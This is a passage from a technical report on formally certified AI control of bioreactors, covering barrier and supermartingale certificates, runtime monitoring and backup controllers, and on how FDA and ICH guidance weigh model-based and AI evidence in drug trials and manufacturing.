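| 1 g/L | 7 | 3 to 6 | +1 to +4 |
| 6 g/L | 2 | 3 to 6 | −4 to −1 |

Glucose always rises at the lower limit and falls at the upper limit, so if it starts between them, it stays there. The proof covers every pattern of uptake within the stated range, even one that changes from minute to minute, and doesn't use Monod's equation.

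Now suppose uptake drifts to 0.40. The cells then remove 8 grams per litre a day, so the rate at the lower limit becomes 7 − 8 = −1 and the guarantee no longer holds. According to the equation, glucose would fall from 1 gram per litre to half a gram in about 17 hours. Real cells would consume less as the glucose ran out, but they would also grow less.

The glucose level depends as much on the number of cells as on how much each cell consumes. At an uptake of 0.30, glucose falls below the lower limit once there are more than about 23 billion cells per litre. Early in the run, with only 1 billion cells per litre, it would rise above the upper limit, to nearly 8 grams per litre. The certificate therefore covers steady production but not the days when the culture is growing, which would need a weaker feed and a separate proof.

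The engineers could allow for more variation by widening the model, but a fixed feed can cope with only so much. To keep glucose within both limits, the flow and the cells must satisfy

$$X\,(q_{\max} - q_{\min}) \le D\,(G_{\max} - G_{\min})$$

Here the right-hand side is 5, so the highest and lowest uptake can differ by at most 0.25. A feed with 9 grams of glucose per litre would cover uptakes from 0.15 to 0.40, with no margin at either end.

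A controller that responds to measurements can do better. Suppose it supplies liquid with 10 grams of glucose per litre when measured glucose is below 3.5, and 8 grams otherwise. With uptake anywhere from 0.15 to 0.40, glucose now rises by at least 1 gram per litre a day at the lower limit and falls by at least 1 at the upper limit, so the wider model no longer reduces the margin. However, the guarantee now depends on the glucose probe. An error of up to 2.5 grams per litre would do no harm at the limits, because the controller would still supply the right feed there, but a probe stuck at 5 could let the cells starve.

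This proof takes a few lines of arithmetic, and an engineer could do it without AI. Banner and colleagues' automatic loop held glucose steady without a proof. Many engineers already use model predictive control, a more advanced method that repeatedly forecasts the process and chooses the best next action. A certificate is most likely to help when an AI adjusts several interacting feeds and conditions at once, with too many combinations to check by hand.

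### Barrier certificates

Mathematicians extend the glucose argument to larger systems with a barrier certificate. This is a function *B* that assigns a number to every state of the system. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, give conditions that, in their simplest form, require three levels γ ≤ δ < η such that:

- *B* is at most γ in every starting state.
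- *B* is at least η in every unsafe state.
- If *B* is at most δ now, it is still at most δ at the next step, whatever disturbance occurs within the stated range.

The function's value starts below δ and can never rise above it, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the fixed feed in the glucose example, a suitable function is *B* = (*G* − 3.5)², which equals 6.25 at both limits. Because glucose changes continuously, the last condition requires only that *B* not rise at the boundary. Its rate of change, 2(*G* − 3.5) × *dG*/*dt*, is at most −5 at either limit. When uptake drifts to 0.40, the rate at the lower limit becomes +5 and the certificate fails.

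Finding *B* is easy with one variable and hard with many, so researchers now train neural networks to propose it. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes the general method, in which a network learns from samples of the model's behaviour and a solver then checks the result against the whole model. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, describe a common version of the loop for systems with random disturbances:

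1. A program picks random states and trains the network to meet the conditions there.
2. The verifier divides all possible states into small cells and calculates how much the network's output could vary within each.
3. If these limits are too loose to settle whether a cell passes, the verifier splits it into smaller cells.
4. If a cell definitely fails, the program adds its states to the training data and trains the network again.
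5. The loop ends when every cell passes or time runs out. In the second case, nobody has learned whether the system is safe.

The guarantee depends only on the check, which can also be difficult. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) deals with a common type of network whose output is made up of flat pieces joined at creases. The usual test uses the slope of *B*, which is undefined at a crease, so the verifier needs a different condition there.

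People must also trust the verifier, which may be a large and complicated program. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, identifies a gap between the automated verifier and the proof assistant, the program that checks the overall argument. If the proof assistant accepts the verifier's answer without checking it, a bug in the verifier could make the whole proof worthless. One remedy is to have the verifier record its reasoning so that a small, proven checker can repeat it. Dalrymple's plan for a simple checker requires something like this.

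### The size of system that researchers can certify

Checking every cell soon becomes impractical as variables are added. With 100 intervals for each variable, a model with one variable has 100 cells, one with four has 100 million, and one with ten has 10²⁰. Splitting only the difficult cells helps, but the number can still grow very quickly. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) states that existing methods of finding certificates for random systems do not scale well to large or continuous ones. It proposes obtaining certificates from reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards, but the researchers have so far tested the idea only on a small grid world.

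Alavi and colleagues handled much larger systems by requiring them to be monotone, meaning that raising any variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The worst case in a cell is then at its corner, so the verifier can check a few points instead of searching the whole cell. Under certain conditions, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659, the largest system they certified.

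A cell culture is not monotone, because more glucose leads to more cells but more cells leave less glucose. Alavi and colleagues point out that mathematicians can embed any such system in a larger monotone one, though the resulting limits may be too loose to be useful. Their main theorem also assumes that danger lies in only one direction, but glucose can be too high or too low. Their benchmarks include population dynamics and a model of how cells make proteins, but no bioreactor.

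Model size may not be the main obstacle to certifying control of a bioreactor. The standard model has four variables, and a useful guarantee about glucose needs only one or two. A more detailed model would have more variables, but each new equation for the cells' metabolism would also add constants that engineers have to measure.

### When the guarantee is a probability

A barrier certificate rules out failure completely, which is impossible if large random disturbances can occur. Researchers then use a supermartingale certificate, which limits the probability of failure. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, name biochemical processes with uncertain inputs among the systems that need such limits. Their basic rule uses a function *V* that is never negative and meets two conditions:

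$$\mathbb{E}[V(\text{next state})] \le V(\text{current state}) \quad \text{inside the safe region}$$

$$V \ge 1 \quad \text{outside it}$$

The probability of ever leaving the safe region is then at most the starting value of *V*, because *V* cannot rise on average. If *V* started at 0.03 and reached 1 in more than 3% of runs, its average would rise above 0.03.

For example, suppose glucose is 20 steps above its lower limit and has no upper limit. Each hour it moves one step down with probability 40% or one step up with probability 60%. If *d* is the number of steps above the lower limit, the function *V* = (2/3)^*d* meets both conditions. The certificate shows that the chance of ever reaching the lower limit is at most (2/3)²⁰, or 0.03%.

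| Chance of a step down each hour | Chance of ever reaching the limit |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.03% |
| 45% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 100% |

A shift from 40% to 45% makes failure 60 times as likely. At 50%, glucose is certain to reach the limit eventually, though often not within a two-week run. So a very small certified probability can depend on a number engineers know only roughly.

### Watching for a broken assumption

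Someone also has to notice when the model stops being accurate. This is hard when disturbances are random, because one bad reading may be chance. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a betting game. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that *V* will rise by more than the certificate allows. It raises an alarm if its money reaches 20 units. If the certificate holds, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however long the monitor runs.

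A theorem limits false alarms, but there is no equally general guarantee that the monitor will detect a real problem in time. Giacobbe and colleagues tested it on simulated systems whose behaviour they had changed. The table shows the results for the version that performed best on average, which gives most weight to earlier readings from similar states. The last column converts the delays into days, assuming one reading every 12.5 minutes, the rate of Banner and colleagues' glucose probe.

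| Change to the simulated system | Runs with an alarm, out of 50 | Median delay in readings | Equivalent time for the glucose probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 12% heating loss | 50 | 732 | 6 days |
| Building, 8% heating loss | 50 | 3,043 | 26 days |
| Controller weakened by 20% | 50 | 2,264 | 20 days |
| Controller weakened by 5% | 16 | – | – |
| Tanks, burst probability 45% | 34 | 28,507 | 247 days |
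| Tanks, burst probability 35% | 0 | – | – |

A 14-day bioreactor run would end before most of these alarms. The comparison is rough, because the delay depends on the size of the change relative to the random noise, and a cell culture might be more or less noisy. But it suggests that statistical monitors may be too slow for a single batch. Combining evidence from many batches could help a manufacturer detect a slow drift, though it would come too late for the first batches affected.

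The glucose example is easier to monitor because its guarantee allows no exceptions. Engineers can rearrange the mass balance to calculate uptake from the flow, the cell count and the change in glucose, and raise an alarm if the result is above 0.30. They still have to allow for noise. If glucose changes by 1 gram per litre a day, it changes by less than 0.01 grams per litre between readings, which a probe may not detect. The change over half a day would be much easier to detect.

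### Switching to a backup

An alarm is useful only if a better action is available. Giacobbe and colleagues do not specify that action, leaving it to future work. Ammann proposes switching to a backup controller, in which case the proof has to show that the switch will happen while the backup can still keep the system safe.

The old fixed feeding schedule is a good backup if the AI controller is faulty, but not necessarily if the cells change. In the glucose example, if uptake had drifted to 0.40, returning to the old feed would not help because it contains too little sugar for the cells' increased uptake. A backup feed with 10 grams per litre would work, because glucose would rise again at the lower limit.

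If the system is set to switch to the richer feed when glucose falls to 1.5 grams per litre, it has nearly ten hours to make the switch before glucose reaches the lower limit of 1. A probe that reads every 12.5 minutes would have more than 40 chances to trigger the switch in that time. Staff who take samples every 12 hours could miss the whole period. If they found glucose at 0.6 and then changed the feed, the cells would remain below the limit for about eight more hours.

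Bioreactors change slowly, so a backup controller has more time to act than in most safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, where it may have to act within seconds. The extra time makes backup control one of the more promising parts of the case for guaranteed-safe AI in bioreactors, as long as a different feed, temperature or gas flow can fix the problem. The backup also needs a sensor that does not fail along with the main one.

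### Reusing a certificate after a change

Manufacturers often change a process, and repeating the whole proof each time could take a lot of work. Lutz and colleagues developed a way to keep part of the guarantee when the system's behaviour changes only in a known set of states. Their certificates guarantee a probability of at least ρ that the system will reach a target while avoiding dangerous states. A certificate assigns each state a value, which must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in dangerous states. The value must also fall on average at each step until the system reaches the target or the value reaches 1/(1 − ρ).

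If *c* is the lowest value of the certificate in the changed states, and *c* is at least 1, the new guarantee is

$$\rho' = \min\left(\rho,\; 1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

The formula counts any entry into the changed states as a failure. In one example, a robot has at least an 88% chance of crossing from one room to the next without hitting a wall. Then another room nearby becomes unsafe. The lowest value of the certificate in that room is about 3.3, so the robot has at most a 30% chance of entering it, and the guarantee falls to 70%. The calculation needs no new training and took about a thousandth of the computing time of a new certificate.

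This would suit some changes to a bioreactor. If a new antifoam affected the cells only at high temperatures that the culture rarely reaches, most of the guarantee might still hold. But a new cell line changes glucose uptake in every state, including the starting states. If the certificate's value is below 1 anywhere in the changed region, Lutz and colleagues' method gives no guarantee. For glucose, the engineers would have to measure the new uptake range, which could take months, and then redo the proof, which would take seconds.

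### What a glucose certificate leaves out

A batch can be worthless even if glucose stays between 1 and 6 grams per litre for the entire run, for example because the tank is contaminated. A single bacterium that divides every hour will have more than 4 billion descendants after 32 hours. They would soon use up the oxygen and sugar, so the probes would probably detect the problem, but no backup controller could rescue the product. A virus may be harder to notice because it does not consume glucose. Manufacturers prevent contamination with filters, sterile equipment and tests, which a model of the feed does not cover.

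A proof can cover sensor errors only up to a stated limit, as in the example where the controller tolerates a probe that is wrong by 2.5 grams per litre. A soft sensor can also drift without breaking, for instance if a new ingredient changes how the liquid scatters light. Regular laboratory samples would reveal the drift, so a certified controller would still need some of the manual checks that automation is supposed to replace.

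Raw materials vary too. If a faulty delivery contained 6 grams of glucose per litre instead of 8, the guarantee for the fixed feed would fail even with normal cells. That error is easy to test for, but variation in trace ingredients is harder to detect. Some of the enzymes that build sugar chains need manganese, for example, so a small difference in manganese between deliveries can change the product while glucose and growth look normal.

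How much of product quality a certificate could cover depends on the attribute. The rate of glycation depends directly on glucose concentration. If each gram per litre of glucose glycates about 1% of the product per day, and the product spends an average of one day in the tank, keeping glucose below 6 grams per litre would keep average glycation below about 6%. Engineers would have to measure the rate, but they could extend the proof from glucose to glycation with one more equation.

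The pattern of sugar chains is much harder to predict, because it depends on many enzymes inside the cell. Researchers have built models of it, and *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) cites work on controlling both the yield and the sugar chains of antibodies. But no general equation, comparable to a mass balance, gives the pattern for every cell line and feed. A certificate could use a fitted model only with a wide allowance for error, and that allowance is hard to check during a run because laboratory results arrive late.

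The modelling premise therefore holds well for glucose, reasonably well for glycation, and much less well for the attributes that depend most on the cells' internal machinery, including some that determine whether a company can sell the batch.

### The Birmingham and AstraZeneca pilot

ARIA's pilot on this subject brings together AstraZeneca and two computer scientists at the University of Birmingham, Mirco Giacobbe and Leonardo Stella. The university's *Safeguarded AI TA3* project record gives a start date of 27 January 2025 and an end date of 30 November 2027. The end date is 20 months after ARIA had expected its first round of pilots to finish.

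The University of Birmingham's *Research Fellow* (2025), a job advertisement from February, is the clearest account of the plan. The researcher would develop mathematical models of biopharmaceutical manufacturing and algorithms to verify them, with a focus on formal safety specifications. The university wanted methods for random systems with very large or continuous sets of states, where existing certificates work least well. It hoped the work might shape future regulatory standards. Another advertisement, on jobRxiv, sought someone to work on data-driven and safe control of these processes.

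Part of the pilot aims to predict the shelf life of biological drugs. The University of Birmingham also advertised for a biochemist to work in AstraZeneca's laboratories in Cambridge, measuring how these drugs degrade. Shelf life may be an easier place to start than cell culture, because a protein in a vial has no metabolism and laboratories can store many identical samples under controlled conditions. A certificate could put an upper bound on the probability that a drug degrades too far before its expiry date, though it would not make a bioreactor safer to control.

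Giacobbe has helped develop much of the relevant theory, including the probability certificates and the betting monitor. The published tests of the monitor used simulated buildings, tanks and other control problems, not cell cultures. ARIA also funds his separate theory project on supermartingale certificates, so these advances may not have come from the AstraZeneca pilot.

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to describe a certified AI controller running a real bioreactor, at Birmingham or elsewhere. AstraZeneca also has a separate five-year programme with University College London that aims to improve antibody production with AI, automation and digital twins, according to UCL's *Research Fellow in AI-assisted Bioprocess Purification* (2025). A certified controller may have to compete with the results of that programme.

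## How the FDA and other regulators weigh model-based evidence about drugs

A certificate for a trial design or a dose has commercial value only if regulators treat it as evidence. No drug regulator appears to have published rules on formal proofs, but regulators do have rules on mathematical models, which companies have long used in drug applications. Because a proof about a drug is always a proof about a model, those rules are the best available guide to how much weight regulators would give a proof.

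The main guideline on model-based evidence is M15, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry associations agree on common standards. The regulators adopted it on 29 January 2026. EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) has applied in the EU since 23 July. The American version, FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), came out in June.

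Model-informed drug development is the regulators' name for using modelling and simulation as evidence about a drug. The M15 guideline covers every kind of model, from simple equations for the concentration of a drug in the blood to AI. It isn't binding in the United States, where a company may use another approach that satisfies the law.

### The six elements of M15

Under M15, a company fills in an assessment table for each question it wants a model to help answer. The company should discuss the table with the regulator while planning the work and submit it again with the results.

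| Element | What the company states |
|---|---|
| Question of interest | The question about the drug, which may be broader than the model's own task |
| Context of use | What the model does, what data went into it and what other evidence there is |
| Model influence | How much weight the model's results carry compared with the other evidence |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | How severe the harm could be and how likely a wrong decision is to cause it |
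| Model risk | Influence and consequence combined |
| Model impact | How far the approach departs from what regulators normally expect |

The company rates the last four as low, medium or high and gives its reasons. For example, a model has low influence if the company has measured a drug's concentration in 200 patients and uses the model only to estimate concentrations at a few body weights it did not test. The influence is high when the decision rests on the model alone.

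Model risk is high when influence and consequence are both high, and low when both are low. When they differ, the company has to argue for a rating, because ICH gives no formula for combining them.

Model risk depends on how heavily a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do, not on the probability that the model is wrong, so improving the model does not lower it. Regulators use the risk rating to decide how much evidence they need that the model is good enough. They use model impact mainly to judge how unusual the proposal is, and therefore how early they and the applicant should talk.

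### Verification, validation and applicability

ICH divides the evaluation of a model into three parts. An antibiotic that drips into a vein at a constant rate makes a simple example. If the pump delivers *R* milligrams an hour and the body clears the drug from *CL* litres of blood an hour, the concentration settles at

$$C = \frac{R}{CL}$$

| Part | What the company must show | A mistake it could reveal |
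|---|---|---|
| Verification | The code has no errors, the equations match the stated assumptions and the calculations are accurate | Someone entered clearance in litres per day instead of litres per hour |
| Validation | The model agrees with data and existing knowledge | Patients clear the drug more slowly than the model predicts |
| Applicability | The data and model are adequate for this particular use | All the measured patients had healthy kidneys, but the drug is for people with kidney disease |

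A formal proof is a very strong form of verification. Suppose a pump delivers 10 milligrams of a drug an hour, and the model assumes that patients clear 2 to 5 litres an hour. If the concentration must stay between 2 and 6 milligrams per litre, a verifier can prove that it will settle between 2 and 5. But if some patients clear only 1 litre an hour, their concentration will reach 10, and only blood tests would reveal the problem.

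Companies usually verify models by reviewing and testing their code, and the FDA wants the code and data to be available to its reviewers. A certificate could replace some of that review and testing. Reviewers would still have to read the statement the certificate proves and decide whether it is the right statement to prove.

Proofs can also help with one part of validation. Regulators want companies to test how much a model's conclusions depend on its assumptions and estimated values, usually by changing the values and rerunning the model. A proof that covers every clearance from 2 to 5 litres an hour completes this test for that range. But the choice of range is a claim about patients, which the company has to support with data. ICH encourages companies to test models on independent data and warns that this can be essential for some uses.

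Regulators' vocabulary can mislead computer scientists. In computer science, formal verification means proof, whereas regulators use "verification" for any check that the calculations are right. Some AI developers also use "validation" for the stage at which they tune a model, a usage that FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) explicitly avoids.

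### One submission, assessed twice

In a hypothetical example, a company uses AI for two decisions about this antibiotic, which it hopes to sell as a pneumonia treatment. The AI has designed a Phase 3 trial that compares two doses with an existing drug and drops the less promising dose halfway through. A certificate shows that the chance of a false success is at most 2.5% for all cure rates between 40% and 95%.

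The AI has also chosen a dose for people with severe kidney disease, none of whom has yet received the drug. The company supports this dose only with a physiological model and a proof that the drug's concentration stays within limits for every clearance the model allows.

ICH wrote M15 mainly for evidence like the dose prediction. A company would normally defend an adaptive design under separate statistical guidelines, but rating both in the same table makes them easier to compare. The ratings below are one plausible judgement.

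| Row of the table | Adaptive design | Dose in severe kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Is the chance of a false success at most 2.5%? | Is 10 milligrams an hour safe and effective? |
| Context of use | A statistical model of cure rates, with no other evidence on the error rate | A model built from data on other patients, with no measurements from these |
| Model influence | High | High |
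| Consequence of a wrong decision | High, because very ill people could receive a useless drug | High, because the dose could be toxic or too weak |
| Model risk | High | High |
| Model impact | Medium, because regulators know such designs but want a justification | High, because regulators would normally expect measurements from such patients |
| Technical criterion | The error stays within its limit at all plausible cure rates | Predictions match measurements in people with severe kidney disease |
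| Does the proof meet the criterion? | Yes, if the range of cure rates and the statistical model are right | No |

A proof changes none of the four ratings in either column. Influence depends on what other evidence the company has, and consequence depends on what could happen to patients. Model impact depends on what regulators are used to, so a machine-checked certificate might raise it at first.

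The proof matters in the last row of the table. For the trial design, it meets a criterion that the company would otherwise have to approximate by running simulations at selected cure rates. For the dose, it confirms a calculation that few reviewers would have doubted, but it does not show whether the kidney patients clear the drug as quickly as the model assumes.

The company could lower the ratings for the dose by collecting data. Giving a few of these patients a small dose and testing their blood would make the decision depend less on the model. Regular blood tests during treatment would reduce the harm from a wrong prediction, because doctors could slow the pump.

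### FDA's draft guidance on AI

From 2016 to 2023, the FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in regulatory decisions proposes seven steps for establishing that an AI model's output is credible.

1. State the question that the AI will help answer.
2. State the context of use, including any other evidence.
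3. Rate the model risk from the AI's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.
4. Plan how to show that the AI is credible enough for that level of risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the AI is adequate for this use.

The first three steps closely resemble those in M15, partly because both documents borrow from the same engineering standard for medical devices. The fourth step takes the most work. For a high-risk model, FDA may ask how the developers built and trained it, where the data came from and how they prevented bias. It wants the model tested on data not used in development, for example from a different clinical trial, with a confidence interval for every measure of performance. If a person makes the final decision with the AI's help, the company should test the person and the AI together.

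The FDA illustrates the risk rating with two hypothetical cases. In one, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and an AI alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The AI's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, an AI checks from images whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A mistake could lead to wrong doses, but staff also measure a sample of vials from every batch, so the AI's influence is low and the risk is medium.

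If a model is not credible enough, the FDA suggests adding other kinds of evidence, testing more rigorously or training on more data, introducing safeguards, changing the modelling approach, or narrowing or abandoning the model's use. The draft has no provision for formal proof. A company could present a proof as more rigorous testing or as part of a safeguard, but in the hospital case the company would still need data on which patients have the reaction.

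Proof could matter more for an AI that designs trials. If the company relied on the AI's own assurance that a design controls the error rate, the AI's influence would be high, and FDA could reasonably ask how the developers trained it. If a separate checker confirmed the error rate, the AI would only have suggested the design, and its influence would be low. Reviewers would then have less reason to ask about its training data, just as they don't ask how a statistician thought of a design. But independent simulations could have the same effect, so the company might not need a proof.

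The draft does not cover drug discovery. It also excludes purely operational uses, such as allocating staff or drafting documents, unless they affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. The boundary is unclear in places. In RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*, Tala Fakhouri, FDA's contact for the draft when it came out, describes a grey area in running trials and in manufacturing, where a company's use of AI may never appear in an application but inspectors can still examine it. Software that schedules visits or reminds patients to report symptoms could fall into this area.

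The FDA had not finalised the draft by 20 October 2026, judging by its *Newly Added Guidance Documents* list. The delay may continue. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the agency has lost its commissioner and its chief AI officer, although the acting commissioner still calls AI a top priority. The final version may have a different title, because an executive order now requires the agency to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

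In January 2026 the FDA and EMA also agreed on ten short principles, published as EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Several repeat ideas from M15 and the FDA draft, such as a clear context of use and checks in proportion to the risk. Others deal with ethics, legal standards, expertise, software design, plain language and monitoring after deployment.

Two of the principles are most relevant to proofs. The first is that companies should document their data and analytical decisions in a traceable and verifiable way, and a certificate would help document the analysis. The second is that they should test how well the complete system, including the people who use it, predicts, so a proof about the software alone would not be enough.

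### What regulators have accepted before

Companies most often replace human studies with models when they need to know how one drug affects the concentration of another. The cancer drug ibrutinib is an example. An enzyme in the liver and gut, CYP3A, breaks it down, so any drug that blocks the enzyme can raise ibrutinib's concentration. In a study of 18 volunteers, a strong blocker raised total exposure to ibrutinib about 24-fold.

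Testing every weaker blocker would have taken many more studies, so the developers used a physiological model to predict that two moderate blockers would raise exposure six- to ninefold in people who had not eaten. FDA included this prediction in the drug's original 2013 label. A later study in patients found that the antibiotic erythromycin, one of the two blockers, raised exposure about threefold. The conditions differed, and food affects the interaction, but the model seems to have overestimated the increase, which is the safer kind of error.

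Regulators accepted the ibrutinib model because the question was narrow and the volunteer study had already shown how the drug behaved when the enzyme was almost completely blocked. The model predicted a case between that extreme and no blocking. ICH's 2024 M12 guideline has since set out when companies may use such models in place of interaction studies.

Natpara is a hormone for people whose bodies make too little of it to control calcium. Patients injected it once a day, and many still lost too much calcium in their urine. When FDA reviewed the drug, its own reviewers used a published model of calcium and bone to simulate other dosing schedules. The simulations suggested that smaller, more frequent doses, or a slow release, would work better.

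FDA nevertheless approved the once-daily schedule in January 2015, because that was the schedule the company had tested in a randomised trial of 124 people. It required the company to study other schedules after approval. FDA accepted the model as a reason to run a new trial, but not as a substitute for one. A proof that the simulated schedule was the best possible under the model's equations would probably not have changed the decision, since nobody had tested it on enough patients.

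The most encouraging precedent for proofs is PROCOVA, a statistical method from the company Unlearn. An AI trained on earlier trials predicts how each new participant would fare without the experimental treatment. Researchers then use the prediction to adjust the comparison between the treatment and control groups, much as they might for age. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency issued a formal opinion supporting the method for Phase 2 and 3 trials whose outcome is a continuous measurement, such as a score on a memory test.

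If ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the real outcomes, the number of patients needed for the same power is roughly

$$n_{\text{adjusted}} = (1-\rho^2)\,n$$

A correlation of 0.5 therefore means the trial needs 25% fewer patients. If a company enrols 25% fewer people on this basis but the correlation turns out to be only 0.2, a trial planned for 90% power would have about 82%. Its Type I error rate would remain close to the intended level, because researchers assign treatment at random and the AI makes its predictions without data on who gets which treatment.

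Unlearn supported the method with mathematical arguments, simulations and a new analysis of a completed Alzheimer's trial. The mathematics was persuasive because the protection against false positives doesn't depend on how well the AI predicts. Poor predictions reduce the trial's statistical power, but they don't make patients more likely to receive a useless drug. Few other uses of AI in medicine have this property. Dose prediction doesn't, because a bad prediction can directly harm the patient.

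The FDA may soon give models more weight in choosing the first dose for human volunteers. Its June 2026 draft guidance, *Quantitative Systems Pharmacology (QSP)-Based Dose Selection for Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level*, covers using models of a drug's mechanism to find the smallest dose likely to have an effect. The agency wants to rely less on animal toxicity studies for this purpose. According to AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026), the FDA expects the approach to be particularly useful for drugs that strongly activate the immune system.

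TGN1412, the antibody from the 2006 London trial, was such a drug. *Industry seeks clarity, flexibility, harmonization in guidance for QSP approach* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that companies have asked for changes to the draft, including clearer rules, more freedom to change doses and consistency with international standards.

### Rules on adaptive trials

Regulators are most likely to give weight to a proof when it concerns an adaptive design, because they already require companies to control the error rates of these designs. The FDA's current guidance on adaptive designs dates from 2019. In June 2025, ICH published a draft international guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (E20), which does not replace regional rules until it is final (On Biostatistics, 2025). The FDA had not issued a final version by 20 October 2026, and the next ICH assembly was due to meet in November.

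Both documents allow a company to show by simulation that a design controls Type I error when no formula can do so. In its 2019 guidance, FDA asks for a report that describes the simulated scenarios, explains why they are sufficient, and includes the results and the computer code. Simulating more trials makes the estimate for each scenario more precise, but it does not show the error rate at cure rates the company did not simulate. An estimated error rate of 2.5% is uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction with 10,000 simulated trials, and by about 0.1 with 100,000.

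Continuous Simulation Extension would close that gap within a chosen region of cure rates. The company would then have to explain why the region is wide enough, which is easier than explaining why a few dozen scenarios are sufficient.

In the E20 draft, regulators address reliable estimates of how well a drug works and the integrity of the trial, as well as error rates, as pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials* summarises. Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate benefits because they stop when results happen to look unusually good.

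A trial with 90% power might check its results halfway and stop if the p-value is below 0.005. If the drug works exactly as well as the company hoped, the trial stops early about 31% of the time, and in those cases it overestimates the drug's benefit by about 50% on average. A certificate for the error rate would be correct but would not cover this overestimate. A verifier could in principle also bound the overestimate if the company included that in the specification.

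Trial integrity depends mostly on how people behave. If doctors learn halfway through the trial that one dose looks better, they may recruit different patients or treat them differently. Companies prevent this by restricting who sees the interim results, and mathematics can do little to help.

*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies also objected to having to justify choosing an adaptive design at all, and argued that ordinary designs need less justification. Even with a proof of error control, a company would still have to explain to regulators why adapting the trial is better than running a simpler one.

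### Rules on Bayesian trials

Bayesian trials combine new results with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what researchers believed beforehand. This can reduce the number of patients a trial needs, but it makes the usual limit on Type I error harder to apply.

Suppose researchers test a drug in children after trials in adults suggested a benefit of 2 points on a symptom scale. The children's trial can measure the benefit with a standard error of 1 point. Because children may respond differently, the researchers treat the adult evidence as less precise, with a standard error of 2. If the children's trial finds a benefit of *x* points, the combined estimate weights each result by its precision:

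$$\text{combined estimate} = \frac{x/1^2 + 2/2^2}{1/1^2 + 1/2^2} = \frac{x + 0.5}{1.25}$$

The researchers declare success if the combined evidence gives at least a 97.5% probability that the drug helps.

| | Children's data alone | With adult evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit needed in the children's trial | 1.96 points | 1.69 points |
| Chance of success if the drug does nothing in children | 2.5% | 4.5% |
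| Chance of success if the true benefit is 2 points | 52% | 62% |

The adult evidence raises power, but it also raises the Type I error above the usual 2.5%. If the researchers tightened the rule until the error returned to 2.5%, they would again need a benefit of 1.96 points and would lose the added power.

FDA published a draft guidance on Bayesian trials on 12 January 2026. A sponsor can still set a success rule that meets a conventional Type I error limit. If borrowing earlier evidence makes that limit unsuitable, the sponsor can agree other criteria with FDA, but has to justify the prior and simulate how the design would perform under different assumptions. FDA's drug centre also plans separate guidance on using earlier evidence in children's trials (*CDER Guidance Agenda*, 2026).

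A verifier could confirm every number in the table above without settling the main dispute, which is whether adult results are a good guide to results in children. As regulators become more willing to accept Bayesian borrowing, more of the argument will be about the prior and less about a fixed error limit. That makes proofs less decisive in the trials where companies have the most to gain from using fewer patients.

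### Would a proof earn credit?

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can fairly argue that regulators already favor the practices it requires. A company that follows M15 has to write down its question, assumptions and criteria for success, preferably before it sees the results, and anyone who builds a certificate must do much the same. EMA's opinion on PROCOVA also shows that a regulator can accept AI in the main analysis of a trial when mathematics limits the damage a bad prediction can do.

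Sceptics can reply that regulators care most about whether a model agrees with data, so a proof strengthens the part of the evidence they doubt least. The FDA accepted predictions about ibrutinib after a study in volunteers, but asked for another trial of Natpara despite a plausible simulation. Its draft guidance on AI devotes far more space to training and test data than to checking code.

The sceptics are right that proving a dose correct in a model of the body would barely help a company that had no measurements. The supporters have a better case on error rates. Running a trial once doesn't show how often its design fails, so regulators have to rely on calculation or simulation, and a guarantee over a whole range of cure rates is better evidence than simulations at a few points. But regulators already approve adaptive designs based on such simulations, so a guarantee would probably just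 mean that they ask fewer questions.

Saving a month in the review of a Phase 3 design would add $15–24 million in sales for a drug that wins approval, assuming sales of $500,000–800,000 per day. With a 58% chance of approval, the expected gain is $9–14 million. Proofs would have to save a month for 20 to 35 drugs every year to add $300 million in annual sales. The FDA approved about 35 new drugs a year in the 2010s, and many of them did not need a complicated adaptive trial, so these savings alone are unlikely to reach that level.

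A sponsor could test whether a certificate saves time by bringing one to FDA's meeting programme for complex and innovative trial designs, where companies can discuss a design with the agency's statisticians before the trial begins. FDA has also proposed a pilot programme on AI in early-phase trials, but companies and academics want the agency to set specific metrics and goals first, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. One such metric could be how many extra simulations reviewers request with and without a certificate.

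## What drug manufacturing rules allow an AI controller to do

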